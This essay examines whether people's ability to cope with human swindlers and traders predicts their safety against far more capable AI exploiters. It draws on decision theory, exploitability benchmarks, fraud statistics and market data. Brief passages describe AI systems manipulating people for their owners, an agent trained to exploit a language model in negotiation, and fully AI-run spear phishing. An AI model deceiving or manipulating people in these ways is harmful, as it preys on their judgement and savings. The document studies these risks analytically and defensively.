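# Does human functioning among human exploiters predict safety against superhuman ones?

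## The argument and the ideas needed to test it

In decision theory and game theory, one agent exploits another when it gains at the other's expense by using a systematic flaw in how the other decides. People have many such flaws. They reverse a choice when the question is reworded, misjudge odds and lose savings to swindlers. Yet most people hold jobs, raise families and keep most of what they earn. Some writers infer that an agent can be exploitable and still do well. If this also holds against stronger exploiters, it should reassure people who will have to deal with AI systems more capable than they are, as well as developers whose AI systems will face stronger AI adversaries.

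In steps, the inference is:

1. People violate coherence. Their preferences and beliefs are not consistent enough to rule out every series of trades that would leave them worse off.
2. Other agents exploit people, through these inconsistencies and through other flaws.
3. People function all the same.
4. Exploitability is therefore tolerable, and an agent need not get rid of it in order to do well.

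Critics can grant the first three steps and still reject the fourth. The human record comes almost entirely from peer exploiters, whose general ability is close to their target's. A con artist, for example, has the same kind of brain as his victim and the same number of hours in the day. The record therefore covers only a small capability gap (the difference in general ability between exploiter and target, on some stated measure) and may be a poor guide to a large one. Both sides agree that people lose something to exploiters, but they disagree about how the loss grows as the exploiter gets stronger, and in particular about whether it has already levelled off at human strength.

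### Money pumps and coherence

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the target, that leaves it worse off than at the start. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs are consistent enough that no money pump works on it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because one step up in rank matters more to her than $500. She also prefers C to A, because $1,000 matters more to her than two steps in rank. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with A again, $60 poorer, and her preferences give her no reason to refuse the next round.

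An academic who looks ahead can escape this version. She foresees that once she holds B, she will pay to get A back, so she stops at C. Gustafsson answers with a different order of offers. The dean first offers to end the matter and let her keep A for a small fee. If she declines, he will offer her B, and if she declines that, he will offer her C. At the last offer, she would take C over A. Her real choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. Her real choice at the first offer is between B and A less the fee. She prefers A less the fee, so her foresight leads her to pay for a contract she already had.

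Gustafsson requires that the target know the whole set-up in advance, since a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more. This condition makes sense for a theory of rationality, but it excludes the exploiters of most concern here, whose advantage is that they know more. Philosophers also dispute how much such cases prove. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) or pursue strategies that are clearly worse than some alternative. The inference from human life doesn't depend on such a theorem, because it requires only some inconsistent preferences that permit some pumps, and the dean's case supplies those.

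Evidence from real people favours the third premise. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) reviewed 107 articles on cyclic preferences and money pumps and found no demonstration that anyone had been continually exploited in this way. It did find four experiments on a related flaw, the preference reversal. Suppose a woman prefers lottery A, a likely small prize, to lottery B, an unlikely large one, yet prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 less than she started with. When experimenters put people through trades of this kind, they learned from them. In one of the four experiments, the rate of reversals began at 33 per cent, halved after three rounds and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. In one group in another experiment, the number of reversals fell from 55 to one after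 three transactions.

Nobody meets a human money pump, either because no one offers people the trades or because people notice and change what they want. The experiments support the second explanation when the trap repeats in the same form and its cost is plain. They provide less evidence about an exploiter that varies the trap or hides the cost. Not everyone learns, either. In a recorded interview, a subject of the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein refused to make his preferences consistent even after hearing how they could cost him money.

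Inconsistent beliefs also look harmless where no one is trying to profit from them. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer. Those with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, while those with consistent beliefs were substantially less accurate, and the survey found no evidence that inconsistency caused economic losses. But no one in the study was trying to exploit the inconsistency, so it is evidence about the harm from incoherence in general more than the harm from exploitation.

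*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) extends the tolerant view to AI. Company boards decide by majority vote, and three directors with perfectly orderly preferences can together prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies under heavy competition still use majority voting. Bales argues that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no value, since an exploiter must know of the flaw, want to use it and have the means. He adds that most real exploitation works through economic power, threats, false information or better knowledge, against which coherent preferences give no protection. This makes coherence less valuable, but it also adds to the flaws that a stronger exploiter might use. Bales leaves open whether exploitation of AI by AI would differ from the human kind, for instance because an adversary might obtain the target's source code.

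His conditions of knowledge, motive and means can all change with the exploiter. *Agency and Coherence* points out that agents meet traps at random in inanimate surroundings, while coherent agents seek out incoherent ones to gain from them. This pressure may in turn push AI systems towards coherence. How much an exploiter knows about someone's flaws depends on its ability to predict them. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment from Arbital, claims only that a highly optimised agent will have removed every costly inconsistency that a human could predict. By the same reasoning, a person whose peers can find no money pump to use against them may still have flaws that a better predictor could find.

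### Average loss and worst-case loss

Game theory lets us state the disagreement exactly. Let L(π, σ) be what a strategy π loses per round, relative to optimal play, against an opponent σ. The strategy's average loss A(π) is the mean of L(π, σ) over some population of opponents. An ordinary working life comes closest to measuring this average. The strategy's exploitability E(π) is the maximum of L(π, σ) over all possible opponents, and the opponent that attains the maximum plays a best response, the strategy that gains most against π. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition of exploitability, averaged over the players' positions in the game.

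A third quantity, E_B(π), lies between the two. It is the maximum of L(π, σ) over only the opponents σ that an exploiter with a budget B of ability, data and attempts can reach.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose a player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 30 per cent, independently each round, and scores one point for a win and minus one for a loss.

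| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Loses | Opponent's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the player | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0 |
| Always rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Suppose a player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. An opponent who plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s gains an average of 0.1 × (p − s) a round. If opponents play paper and scissors equally often on average, the player breaks even and sees no sign of a flaw. Its exploitability is still 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins that much a round on average. It takes about 200 rounds to distinguish a 40 per cent rate of rock from an even third by two standard errors.

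Now compare two budgets, B and a larger B′. An exploiter with B′ can do anything that an exploiter with B can do, simply by leaving the surplus unused. The set of reachable opponents therefore grows or stays the same, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. So, for any population of opponents within budget B,

A(π) ≤ E_B(π) ≤ E_B′(π) ≤ E(π).

Human history lets us estimate the first quantity and, from its worst cases, the second at the budget of human exploiters. For a stronger exploiter, both estimates are lower bounds, and no amount of evidence about human exploiters can turn them into upper bounds.

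The inequality does not show that the loss rises. Once an opponent has found "always paper", even the best exploiter gets no more than 0.1 a round. If human life resembles this game, the fourth step of the inference may be sound. The inequality also assumes a frozen target, one that does not learn or change while under attack. A target that refuses to deal with anyone known to be highly capable may lose less to a stronger exploiter than to a weaker one.

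In practice, peers can miss a good deal of a player's exploitability. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, played 43 programs from old programming contests against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each program lost to its most damaging peer by 316.1 points on average. The researchers then trained eight learning algorithms against each program separately, and the best of the eight won 420.3 points on average. The peers thus won about three quarters of what the trained exploiters won, and against most programs between half and all of it. A program with a good average can still have a serious weakness. Phasenbott won 232 points a match on average across the population but lost by 112 to one member of it.

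The trained exploiters' figure is only a lower bound on how much a player can be exploited. Against a poker player that always calls, the general learning method of Timbers and colleagues found 69 per cent of the true exploitability, while a much simpler search, whose built-in assumption happened to match that player, found 99 per cent. Their method also learned to beat a chess program from early in its training but not later versions, probably because it never won a game against them to learn from. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar decline in liar's poker, a bluffing game. Exploiters trained against the AI player Solly gained about 1.0 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions may have had fewer flaws, or flaws that these exploiters could not find, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

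Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns. They propose also measuring how much training the exploiter needs. For the argument about humans and AI, the effort needed to cause a loss matters as much as the size of the loss.

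### What "stronger" can mean

The phrase "a stronger exploiter" runs together four things that can vary separately: general ability, target-specific training, access and scale.

General ability is skill across many tasks and opponents. It does not guarantee high extraction, the amount an exploiter takes per round, deal or year. Timbers and colleagues found that in Leduc poker, a small research version of the game, a player very close to optimal won only 30 per cent of what a best response would have won from a weak opponent. In liar's dice, the same kind of player won 87 per cent. Optimal play in this sense protects the player against loss but is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. For example, someone who plays rock-paper-scissors perfectly at random cannot be exploited, but only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

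Target-specific training means optimising an exploiter against one particular target, whatever its strength against others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a learning agent repeatedly played a negotiation game against a fixed copy of the language model GPT-OSS-120B. The agent did badly at first, but began to exploit the model after roughly 50 training steps and widened its lead from there. The same procedure failed against an agent that played in a tit-for-tat style, where the learner's best response was to cooperate. So target-specific training is powerful only against a target with a weakness to exploit. The skills it teaches may also transfer poorly to other opponents. Lanctot and colleagues trained a learner on the whole population of rock-paper-scissors programs, and it won about 220 points a match. When they held ten programs back from training,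 it won only 120 to 130 against those ten. The attack on Go programs is an extreme case, since the players that beat a superhuman program were otherwise weak.

Access covers what the exploiter can see of the target and how often it can try. The exploiter that Timbers and colleagues built could consult the target's policy while it planned, and in the large games it trained for a day on 68 specialised chips against an opponent that never changed. A swindler can only observe his victim's behaviour, and he may get only one attempt. Anyone who holds a copy of an AI model has far better access to it than a swindler has to his victim, since no one can yet copy a person.

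Scale is the number of targets an exploiter can work on at once. Greater scale can raise the total taken without raising the amount taken from any one target. It also changes which flaws are worth using. A weakness that yields a dollar is not worth an hour of a human swindler's time, but it may be worth using for an automated system that can exploit it in a million people.

Exit (the ability to refuse, leave or stop dealing with the exploiter) and a cap on what the target can lose both limit the damage. A target that loses e points a round, leaves after n rounds and has at most K points at stake loses n × e or K, whichever is smaller. With neither limit, a small flaw can be ruinous. In Gustafsson's extended version of the dean's scheme, the academic pays more than $1,000,000 for the contract she already had.

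Being able to leave helps a target only if it notices its losses, and an exploiter who wins more slowly can take more before the target notices. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player watches only the score and leaves once the score is two standard errors below even. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player notices after about 280 rounds, having lost 28 points. An opponent who plays paper 60 per cent of the time and scissors 40 per cent wins only 0.02 points a round on average, but the player needs about 7,000 rounds to notice and has lost 140 points by then.

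### Human values under unfamiliar inputs

The discussion so far takes the target's goals as given and measures its losses against them. In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that the goals themselves may be a weak point. Machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make them err, and under distributional shift, when inputs differ from those in training. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar failures. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* uses that name for any human counterpart of an AI safety problem. It tentatively pairs drug addiction with reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing the intended task. It also quotes a description of humans as having passed safety tests only "for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

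Dai thought that people probably behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly all around it, not just that they have the odd bug in a rare case. In one of his examples, a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The owner can't rely on intuitions formed in ordinary life to decide whether she may switch it off, or whether saving the game first helps if she never means to resume it.

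Dai described two ways in which AI could push people out of the familiar region. An AI that sincerely tries to help might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or find options they can't resist, like a far stronger form of social media. Its search for what people like best would in effect be a search for adversarial examples. Other AI systems might manipulate people on purpose for their owners' benefit. He thought this kind of manipulation is easier to carry out than to defend against, because the attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values, whereas the defender must tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that.

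The replies were mixed. One AI safety researcher thought the analogy weaker than it looks, because people have explicit reasoning, which should let them detect when something is wrong. The researcher added that this reasoning has worked well in surroundings very unlike those in which humans evolved, while the adversarial examples that fool machines lie close to their training data. A second researcher granted that people behave badly on some inputs but doubted that the comparison was very useful, because the remedies available for people differ so much from those for software. A third commenter asked how a person's values could be mistaken at all, when there is nothing beyond them to be mistaken about. Dai answered that people value things through mental models of the world, and that in a sufficiently alien situation the model fails before the values can apply. Another commenter trusted gut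 feeling over explicit reasoning, because gut feeling is what makes people object when a grand theory of society calls for killing a class of people.

Dai came to see intuition and explicit reasoning as checks on each other. He granted that these checks may stop other humans from exploiting people's weaknesses much of the time, though he thought cults and Nazism might be cases where they failed. He doubted that they would work against a more powerful search for arguments and temptations that get past both. Neither he nor his critics had measurements of how quickly the checks would fail.

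## Fraud between people: what exploiters of similar ability take

Fraud statistics roughly measure how well people's safeguards work against other people. Swindlers are similar in ability to their victims, although many now work in teams, with scripts and practice that their victims lack. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collected 3 million fraud reports, with losses of $15.9 billion. About half of that money went to investment scams, the agency told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The two totals overlap because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints.

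Most fraud victims never complain to anyone official. To estimate total losses, including unreported ones, *Protecting Older Consumers* (FTC, 2025) used an earlier study that compared the lists of victims in nine enforcement cases with the complaints on file. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0 per cent of victims had complained, compared with 6.7 per cent in cases with a higher average. The FTC divided the losses reported for 2024 by these rates. This raised losses under $1,000 from $154 million to $7.7 billion and larger losses from $12.6 billion to about $188 billion, for a total of $195.9 billion. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up $11.8 billion of the reported money. If everyone who lost that much did complain, the total falls to $31.3 billion. The sixfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about how often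 these victims complain.

Household surveys avoid this problem by also reaching people who never complained. In a Federal Reserve survey (2025), 21 per cent of US adults had experienced financial fraud in 2024. The 8 per cent whose fraud did not involve a credit card lost $63 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. They had recovered another $21 billion (Reg Report, *Inflation, prices remain a top concern in U.S. households, Fed says*, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, scaled up the FBI's figures and estimated losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, or $1,009 per household.

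The table below shows each total divided by about 147 million, the number of households implied by the federation's figure. The last column assumes an income of $84,000, close to the US median.

| Estimate | Year | Loss | Per household | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FTC | 2025 | $15.9 billion | $108 | 0.1% |
| Complaints to the FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion | $142 | 0.2% |
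| FTC, low estimate | 2024 | $31.3 billion | $213 | 0.3% |
| Federal Reserve survey | 2024 | $63 billion | $429 | 0.5% |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | $148.2 billion | $1,009 | 1.2% |
| FTC, high estimate | 2024 | $195.9 billion | $1,334 | 1.6% |

These totals measure slightly different things. The FBI's total and any figure derived from it include business losses, for example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that the agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of the losses. But even the highest figure is less than 2 per cent of a typical household's annual income, so on average people do function despite the swindlers.

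### A few victims bear most of the loss

Very few people lose anything like the average. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys households in England and Wales about crime, including unreported crime. For the year to March 2025, it estimated 4.2 million incidents of fraud, of which about 3 million involved a loss. In 70 per cent of those, the victim lost less than £250, in 19 per cent between £250 and £999, and in 1 per cent £10,000 or more. Seventy per cent of the victims who lost money got all of it back. In 40 per cent of all incidents, victims said the fraud had not affected them at all. For the year to June 2026, the ONS estimate rose to 4.5 million incidents.

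In 79 per cent of the incidents in the earlier survey, the victim had no contact with the offender. Many of these were thefts of card or account details, which exploit weaknesses in payment systems rather than in the victim's judgement. The number of frauds therefore overstates how often swindlers exploit people's judgement.

American complaints contain more large losses, partly because people are more likely to report a large loss than a small one. Of those who reported losing money in 2024, 13 per cent lost $10,000 or more, and the FTC found that this group accounted for 93 per cent of all the money reported lost. Losses also vary widely by type of scam. Fraud.org's *New Report* on the top ten scams of 2025 gives a median loss of $2,060 for phishing, $15,000 for friendship and romance scams and $30,000 for investment scams.

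Losses also vary widely within a single type of fraud. About a million people complained to the FTC in 2025 about imposter scams, in which the swindler poses as a bank, a company or an official. Roughly four in five had lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026), and the median loss among the rest was $700, though some lost more than $1 million. Losses totaled $3.5 billion, so the mean among those who lost money was about $17,500, or 25 times the median.

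It is therefore fair to call a population "functional", but that is much weaker evidence of what any one person can withstand. A person's expected loss is the chance that a swindler works on her in earnest, multiplied by what she would then lose. The surveys show that this product is small. The sums lost in investment scams suggest that it is small because few people are targeted in earnest, not because those who are targeted lose little. Someone who has never lost more than £100 may be hard to deceive, or may never have met a swindler who spent three months trying to deceive her.

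The average loss A(π) is around 1 per cent of income, while E_B(π), the worst loss to an exploiter with a human swindler's budget, can be a person's life savings. A cleverer swindler could take little more from people who have already lost everything, but he could increase the number of people who lose that much.

### An investment scam, step by step

Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans more than any other kind of fraud in 2025. The FBI received 61,559 complaints about them, with losses of $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. Most of the scams come from criminal organisations in Southeast Asia, which use trafficked people as forced labour. They typically run as follows:

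1. A stranger makes contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, and soon moves the conversation to a messaging service. Anyone who ignores the message loses nothing.
2. The swindler builds trust, often by introducing the target to a group of supposed investors and industry insiders. This takes time, and one worker can keep up only so many conversations.
3. The target sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform and sees a growing profit on the screen. Suspicion has little to work with, because the swindler controls the evidence.
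4. The swindler encourages larger payments and offers loans. The target may now draw on a pension or sell a house, which gives banks and relatives a chance to notice.
5. The target tries to withdraw the money. The swindler demands taxes and fees first, and then disappears.
6. Another swindler, posing as a law firm or a government official, offers to recover the loss for a fee.

The police can interrupt a scam at any step if they know who the target is. In Operation Level Up, the FBI and the US Secret Service identify people who are being scammed and warn them. In 2025 they notified 3,780 people, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being scammed. Suspicion had therefore failed in most of the scams still running, though the failure rate among all targets may be lower, because those who notice early have usually left before anyone calls. The calls stopped one man from cashing out $750,000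 of retirement savings and one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. Agents referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention.

### Which limits would hold against a cleverer swindler

Suspicion depends most directly on the swindler being no cleverer than his victim. It works when the victim can spot a mistake in the story or has heard the story before. A swindler who could predict her doubts would answer them before she raised them. Human swindlers already do this crudely with fake profits.

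Relatives can judge the situation without having spent months under the swindler's influence, but they often seem to get involved late. Someone other than the victim filed about 16 per cent of reports to the FTC about victims aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole, though relatives may simply be more likely to report large losses. Their help also depends on the victim telling them, and a more persuasive swindler could talk the victim out of it or win the relatives over too.

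Other limits hold even if no one sees through the story. However able the swindler is, a victim can lose only what he owns or can borrow. A request to withdraw the money also limits any swindler, because he cannot both keep the money and pay it out. A cleverer one could delay the request with better excuses or a few small payouts and collect more in the meantime, but he could not meet it in full.

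Banks can stop a payment even when the victim still believes the story. In March 2025, a fraudulent email led a home buyer in Missouri to wire more than $1.3 million to a swindler's account. After the victim complained, the FBI arranged a freeze with the bank. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the transfer and the sending bank recalled it, so no one in Oregon had to outwit the swindler.

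This protection has wide gaps. The FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 such cases in 2025 and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent, of the $1.16 billion at stake. But the amount frozen was equal to only about 3 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI that year. The method works best on bank transfers that are reported quickly, and cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse. Human swindlers already ask for cryptocurrency, which takes no unusual intelligence.

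Reimbursement has similar gaps. In the ONS survey, victims who had lost money were fully reimbursed in 85 per cent of bank and credit account frauds, but in only 40 per cent of frauds in the category that includes investment fraud. Reimbursement also passes the loss on to someone else rather than preventing it.

Arrest works on human swindlers because they have bodies and live somewhere. Joint operations between the FBI and the Indian police led to about 175 arrests in 2025. Borders and poor coordination weaken policing however skilled the swindler is. At least 13 US federal agencies work against scams, each largely on its own, according to the GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026).

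The swindler's time is a different sort of limit because it depends on the cost of human labour, not on how clever anyone is. A machine could remove it just by doing the same work for less money.

### AI at human skill and lower cost

The controlled evidence comes from spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for a specific person. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the email they received.

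| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing email (control group) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Produced entirely by AI | 54% |
| Produced by AI with a human in the loop | 56% |

The AI system did the whole job, from collecting information about each target to profiling their vulnerabilities. With about 25 people in each group, two standard errors on the difference between two of the higher rates are about 28 percentage points. The study therefore shows that the AI of 2024 was roughly as good as the experts, but can't rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

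The gap between 12 and 54 per cent may also help explain why most people lose so little. Ordinary phishing is generic because researching each target takes time. When human experts took that time, about half the recipients clicked, so people may seem resistant largely because few attackers make the effort. A recipient who clicks has not yet lost any money, though, and the study did not test the later steps of a scam.

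Because of ethical concerns, the more recent *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious AI-written emails look instead of testing them on the people they target. One group saw three AI-written emails and another saw three real spear-phishing emails, and both groups also saw two harmless ones. This comparison can show whether the AI's emails are plausible, but not how many people would act on them. AI can also help defend against phishing. Heiding and colleagues had language models judge the intention behind emails, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored well above 90 per cent with few false alarms. It also caught several emails that people had taken to be harmless.

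Lower costs expose more people to fraud even when swindlers become no more skilled. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long scam takes 100 hours of work per target at $5 an hour, and that one target in 50 pays. The swindler spends $25,000 on labour for each success, so he can profit only from people with more than that to lose. If software cuts the cost per target from $500 to $5, the threshold falls to $250. Nearly everyone is then worth targeting with a long scam, even though the software deceives people no better than the swindler did. Whatever the figures, the threshold falls in proportion to the cost per target if the success rate stays the same.

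Official data on AI-assisted fraud are recent and patchy. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. The FBI says swindlers use AI to produce thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to its recipient. In the UK, Brian Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine that the City of London Police received 956 fraud reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of the increase may be because victims have become quicker to suspect AI, though the FBI believes that many others never realise it was involved.

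Complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints to the FBI. Most of that difference seems to come from the mix of crimes, since investment scams made up 19 per cent of the AI complaints and only 7 per cent of all complaints. Within single types of fraud, the comparison goes both ways:

| Type of fraud | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, complaints mentioning AI |
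|---|---|---|
| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech support | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence | $40,100 | $30,400 |

In business email compromise, the swindler impersonates a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The high figure for AI in this category rests on only 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could account for it. Overall, the averages suggest that AI gave swindlers a cheaper tool more than a new level of skill, though victims' guesses about who used AI are weak evidence.

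Losses were also rising fast before AI could have had much to do with it. The FBI's total grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all the AI-related losses, they would explain only about a fifth of the latest year's increase. Most of the growth has been in very large losses. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of people aged 60 and over who reported a loss above $100,000 to the FTC rose from 1,136 to 5,125, while reports of losses below $10,000 rose by only 39 per cent. In the same age group, losses to scams that began on social media rose almost ninefold, and losses paid in cryptocurrency rose more than twentyfold. Better reporting may account for part of these increases. But swindlers had also found easier ways to reach people and to get paid, and reported losses rose fivefold in five years with no change in the capability gap between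 swindlers and victims.

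## Financial markets: fast and professional traders against slower ones

Swindlers are people, so fraud cannot show how people fare against something far more capable. Financial markets may seem to provide that evidence. Anyone who owns shares, directly or through a pension, has money in markets where the most active traders are firms with specialised computers and private data links between cities. No individual can match these firms, yet most savers do well enough. On this view, people already live with exploiters much stronger than any individual, so the human record does cover a large capability gap.

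This objection holds for one kind of trading but not another. On the London Stock Exchange, the fastest firms' gains from speed cost other investors about 0.005 per cent of what they trade. Nearly nine in ten individuals who trade Indian share options lose money in a year, often a large amount relative to their incomes. Professional firms with fast computers are the main winners in both markets.

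### Latency arbitrage, step by step

Latency arbitrage means trading at an out-of-date price before the person who posted it can change it. Suppose a dealer on a stock exchange offers to buy shares at £10.000 and to sell up to 800 at £10.005. He earns his living from the half-penny gap, called the spread. Each share is worth about the midpoint, £10.0025.

1. A related price moves. Share-index futures jump in Chicago, for example, and the share is now worth £10.0075. The news is public, and every fast trader receives it at nearly the same moment.
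2. The dealer's offer to sell at £10.005 is now a quarter of a penny too cheap. It stays open until his cancellation reaches the exchange.
3. The dealer's computer sends the cancellation, while computers at several trading firms send orders to buy all 800 shares.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time. If a buy order comes first, the firm that sent it gets the shares for £2 less than they are worth. The dealer and the other firms receive notices that they were too late.
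5. The dealer posts new prices around £10.0075.

The dealer has to recover the £2 from his other customers. If he does £40,000 of ordinary business for each such loss, he must charge an extra half a basis point (0.005 per cent). Someone who buys £10,000 of shares from him then pays 50p more.

### What the fastest traders take in London

Ordinary market data don't reveal these races, because an order that arrives too late isn't recorded in the list of offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including notices that an order had failed. The UK's market regulator obtained about 2.2 billion of these messages from the exchange, covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

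The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel an offer in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The attempts also had to be too close together for the second participant to have been reacting to the first. The fastest reaction in the data took 29 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs about a fifth of a second, roughly 7,000 times as long.

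The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in one share took up 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for 22 per cent of the trading volume. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

The average race was worth about £2. Profits from races came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races, which bears the cost. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the yearly total at about £60 million in the UK and $5 billion in share markets worldwide, with the worldwide figure ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. They judged the cost too small to worry ordinary households saving for retirement. They also noted that trading in general became cheaper as computers replaced human dealers,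 so savers may be better off than they were before the fast machines arrived.

However, the study measures only one narrow advantage. It leaves out offers that a single firm took without a contest and slower forms of prediction, such as working out that a pension fund is halfway through a large purchase and buying ahead of it. The direct victims are also mostly professionals. In races, the six leading firms took about 80 per cent of the offers, while firms outside the six had posted 58 per cent of the offers taken. A household pays only its share of the dealers' losses, through a slightly wider spread.

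### Indian options: individuals against professional firms

An index option is a bet on the level of a share index on a set day, called its expiry. Suppose the index stands at 50,000 on that day, and a trader spends ₹50 on an option that pays ₹1 for every point the index closes above 50,100. If the index rises by 0.4 per cent, to 50,200, the option pays ₹100 and he doubles his money. If it rises by only 0.2 per cent, to 50,100, the option pays nothing and he loses the full ₹50.

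Millions of Indians trade options and futures, and the country's securities regulator, SEBI, has published unusually detailed studies of how they fare. The latest is Patankar and Rath (2026), *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*. In the year to March 2026, 87.7 per cent of individuals lost money after costs, compared with 90.9 per cent the year before. Individuals lost ₹917 billion in total (about $11 billion at the mid-2025 exchange rate), or ₹117,000 each on average. The figures come from 15 large brokers, which serve about 90 per cent of individual traders. Over five years the losses reached ₹3.85 trillion, according to Business Today's *₹91,685 cr lost*.

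About three quarters of the traders whose incomes SEBI knew declared less than ₹500,000 a year, and this group bore 53 per cent of the losses. If the traders with known incomes are typical, those in this group lost an average of roughly ₹83,000, at least 16 per cent of their declared annual income. That is many times the share of income that the average American household loses to fraud, though the Indian figure covers only people who chose to trade.

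Before costs, one trader's loss in these markets is largely another's gain. Across the whole market, individuals lost ₹722 billion before costs, while firms trading their own money gained ₹445 billion and foreign investors gained ₹139 billion. Firms that used algorithms made 99 per cent of those two groups' profits, although SEBI counted a firm as algorithmic if it placed even one algorithmic order in the year.

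These figures do not prove that the firms set out to exploit anyone. Costs such as brokerage and tax made up about a quarter of the individuals' net loss, and some traders may knowingly pay for the excitement. But NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026) argues that almost every headline number in SEBI's separate study of trading behaviour matches a bias researchers have documented for decades. A firm that quotes prices to such traders can profit from their biases without knowing anything about them individually.

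### The case against Jane Street

In an interim order of July 2025, SEBI accused Jane Street, a large American trading firm, of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Kansal (2025) summarises the order, which covers 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI alleges that the firm traded enough shares and futures to move the index, and accepted losses on those trades because it held much larger positions in options whose value depended on the index.

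According to SEBI's figures, reported in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), the group gained ₹444 billion on index options over the period and lost ₹77 billion on shares and futures, for a net profit of ₹367 billion. SEBI ordered it to deposit ₹48.4 billion as alleged unlawful gains, about 13 per cent of the net profit. Most of the profit therefore came from trading that the order did not treat as unlawful.

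Jane Street denies manipulation and describes the trades as conventional index arbitrage, which means buying in one market and selling in another when the prices of an index and its options drift apart. Its lawyers argued that the bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its positions, as Tiwari (2026) reported in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. The firm also points to reviews in late 2024 by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department, which reportedly found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi's reply on withheld documents*.

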